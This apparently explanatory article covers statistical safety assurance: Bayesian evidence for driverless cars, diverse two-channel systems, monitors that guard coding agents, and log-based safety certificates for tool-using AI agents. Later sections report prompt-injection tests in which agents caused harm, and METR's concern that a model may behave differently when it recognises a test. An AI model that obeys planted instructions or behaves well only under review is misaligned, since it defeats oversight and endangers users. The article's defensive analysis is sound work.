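A strong prior also increases the evidence needed after a failure. With one death, supporting a rate below 4.12 per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate considered possible. Even one death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the death is strong evidence that the cars are not that safe.

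Changing the cars also requires more test driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no more dangerous, but 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure, which is far more than the old version needed.

The worst prior also depends on the question, so reusing it to calculate something else, such as the expected number of deaths, will give an answer that is too optimistic. If the assessor can justify more detailed beliefs, the range of possible priors narrows and the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian calculation (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

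### A prior can do most of the work

The 90% may be no better justified than the detailed prior it replaces. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved to be free of dangerous faults. To do this, the software company would need a record of such outcomes for gateways like its own.

In the mailing-list discussion to which Chambers replied, Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote that paper, described how weak such grounds can be. Strigini (2025) recalled in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the limited flying done before a commercial aircraft is certified adds almost nothing to confidence that accidents occur less than once in a billion hours. Nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence, which Strigini and Littlewood had judged too weak to make such claims plausible. Most large airliners have turned out to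 be safe, but Strigini pointed out that a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be safe too, or will be one of the rare ones that kill many people before engineers fix the design.

Strigini still considers this kind of reasoning more realistic for driverless cars than counting miles alone, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in advance. The method's defence is that it shows how much the conclusion depends on that confidence. The same formula gives the miles that the cars must drive without a death for different starting beliefs:

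| Confidence before testing that the cars meet the target | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the claim depends entirely on the prior. The coding agent's data rule depends on it almost as much. If the company is 90% confident that the leak rate is below 5 in 10 billion actions, a hundredth of the tolerated rate, it needs about 15 million clean actions instead of 60 million. But its existing log of a million actions raises its confidence that the agent meets the data rule only from 90% to 90.4%. If the company publishes both percentages, a customer who doubts the 90% can see that the log adds too little to replace it.

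### The "possibly perfect" channel

Engineers often back up a complex system with a simple one. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, the primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor. It would be wrong to estimate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because an emergency that makes one fail may also be difficult for the other to handle.

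Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system, or channel, is perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault. Whether the channel is perfect doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. They assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, so the whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. If the probabilities of these two events are known, they can validly be multiplied.

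In practice, people have to estimate both, and one mistake could affect both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes:

C + (probability that the complex channel fails) × (probability that the simple channel is imperfect)

They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel failing, and 1 in 100 for the simple channel being imperfect. The bound is then about 2 failures in 100,000 emergencies. Half of that comes from C, so even a flawless proof of the simple channel could only halve the bound. They acknowledge that engineers have no experience estimating the probability of imperfection.

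With small changes, the same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex system. If the coding agent attempts 20 leaks per million actions, and its gateway has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two gives 2 leaks per 100 million actions. Adding 1 per 100 million for common causes gives 3, which is within the data rule's limit of 5. But this is an average over the company's uncertainty about whether the gateway is perfect. If it is imperfect, every attempt might succeed, and all customers with the same gateway would be exposed at once.

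The log shows how often the agent attempts a leak. A single logged leak caused by a fault in the gateway's design can also disprove the claim that the gateway is perfect.

A monitor can enforce its rule perfectly and still cause or allow harm if the rule is flawed. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked exactly as specified and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Likewise, a gateway that perfectly blocks unapproved addresses will still let the coding agent send customer data to an approved one.

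### Certificates computed from logs

A log can also provide the numbers for a guarantee that covers agents other than the one that produced it. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, build a filter, or shield, that permits only certain actions in each situation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Engineers describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it is in a protected directory.
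2. For each situation and type of action, they count in the log how often each result followed. They add a margin of error, and where data are scarce they allow for every possible result.
3. They calculate the highest probability of harm within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the true probabilities are the worst ones within the margins.
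4. They forbid more actions until this probability falls below a chosen limit.

The test used a small grid of 49 cells, nine of them unsafe, where each move had a 16% chance of going astray. For one shield, the certified risk per episode fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. If 120,000 independent episodes passed without harm, the rule of three would give a bound about 900 times lower than 0.023, but only for the agent in the log. The certificate covers every agent that the shield confines, including one trying to cause harm.

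In a simulated file system, the log came from an agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method, which treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The new shield blocked the dangerous actions because the log contained no evidence about them. Baheri and Wei then tested it with a scripted agent and six language-model setups, planting malicious instructions in some episodes. Up to 84.7% of a setup's episodes ended in harm without the shield, while none of 1,050 did with it.

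The guarantee holds with 95% confidence in these experiments if several conditions are met:

- The chosen facts capture everything that affects what an action will do next.
- The engineers' list of possible results for each action is complete.
- The system records harm permanently, and the agent can always stop safely.
- The environment responds in the same way to every agent.
- The engineers decide how many observations to use for each count before they look at the log.

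The assumption about the chosen facts is the hardest to justify, and a log can refute it but not confirm it. When Baheri and Wei deliberately left out whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. When they included that fact, the test found no problems in 15 cases, but it could have missed a dependence on earlier events in the episode. For the coding agent, the facts would have to include whether a file contains company data, which is much harder to determine than a position on a grid.

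### Behaviour that depends on being reviewed

A log of reviewed actions cannot bound the violation rate of an agent or attacker that behaves differently once review ends. An agent that always stays within its limits and one that does so only during review can produce identical logs, however long the review lasts.

This concern also affects tests of real models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect, because the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. METR also knew of some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed.

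METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is useful because it comes from real work instead of a test, but it has the same limit, since the model may behave well only while it expects scrutiny.

Controls that work whatever the agent intends are better evidence here. If the agent has no permission to read customer data, its behaviour under review doesn't matter. Baheri and Wei's certificate likewise still holds if the agent changes its behaviour at any time and for any reason. Both depend on the control remaining in force, so the company has to keep checking the control's configuration after it stops reviewing the agent's actions.
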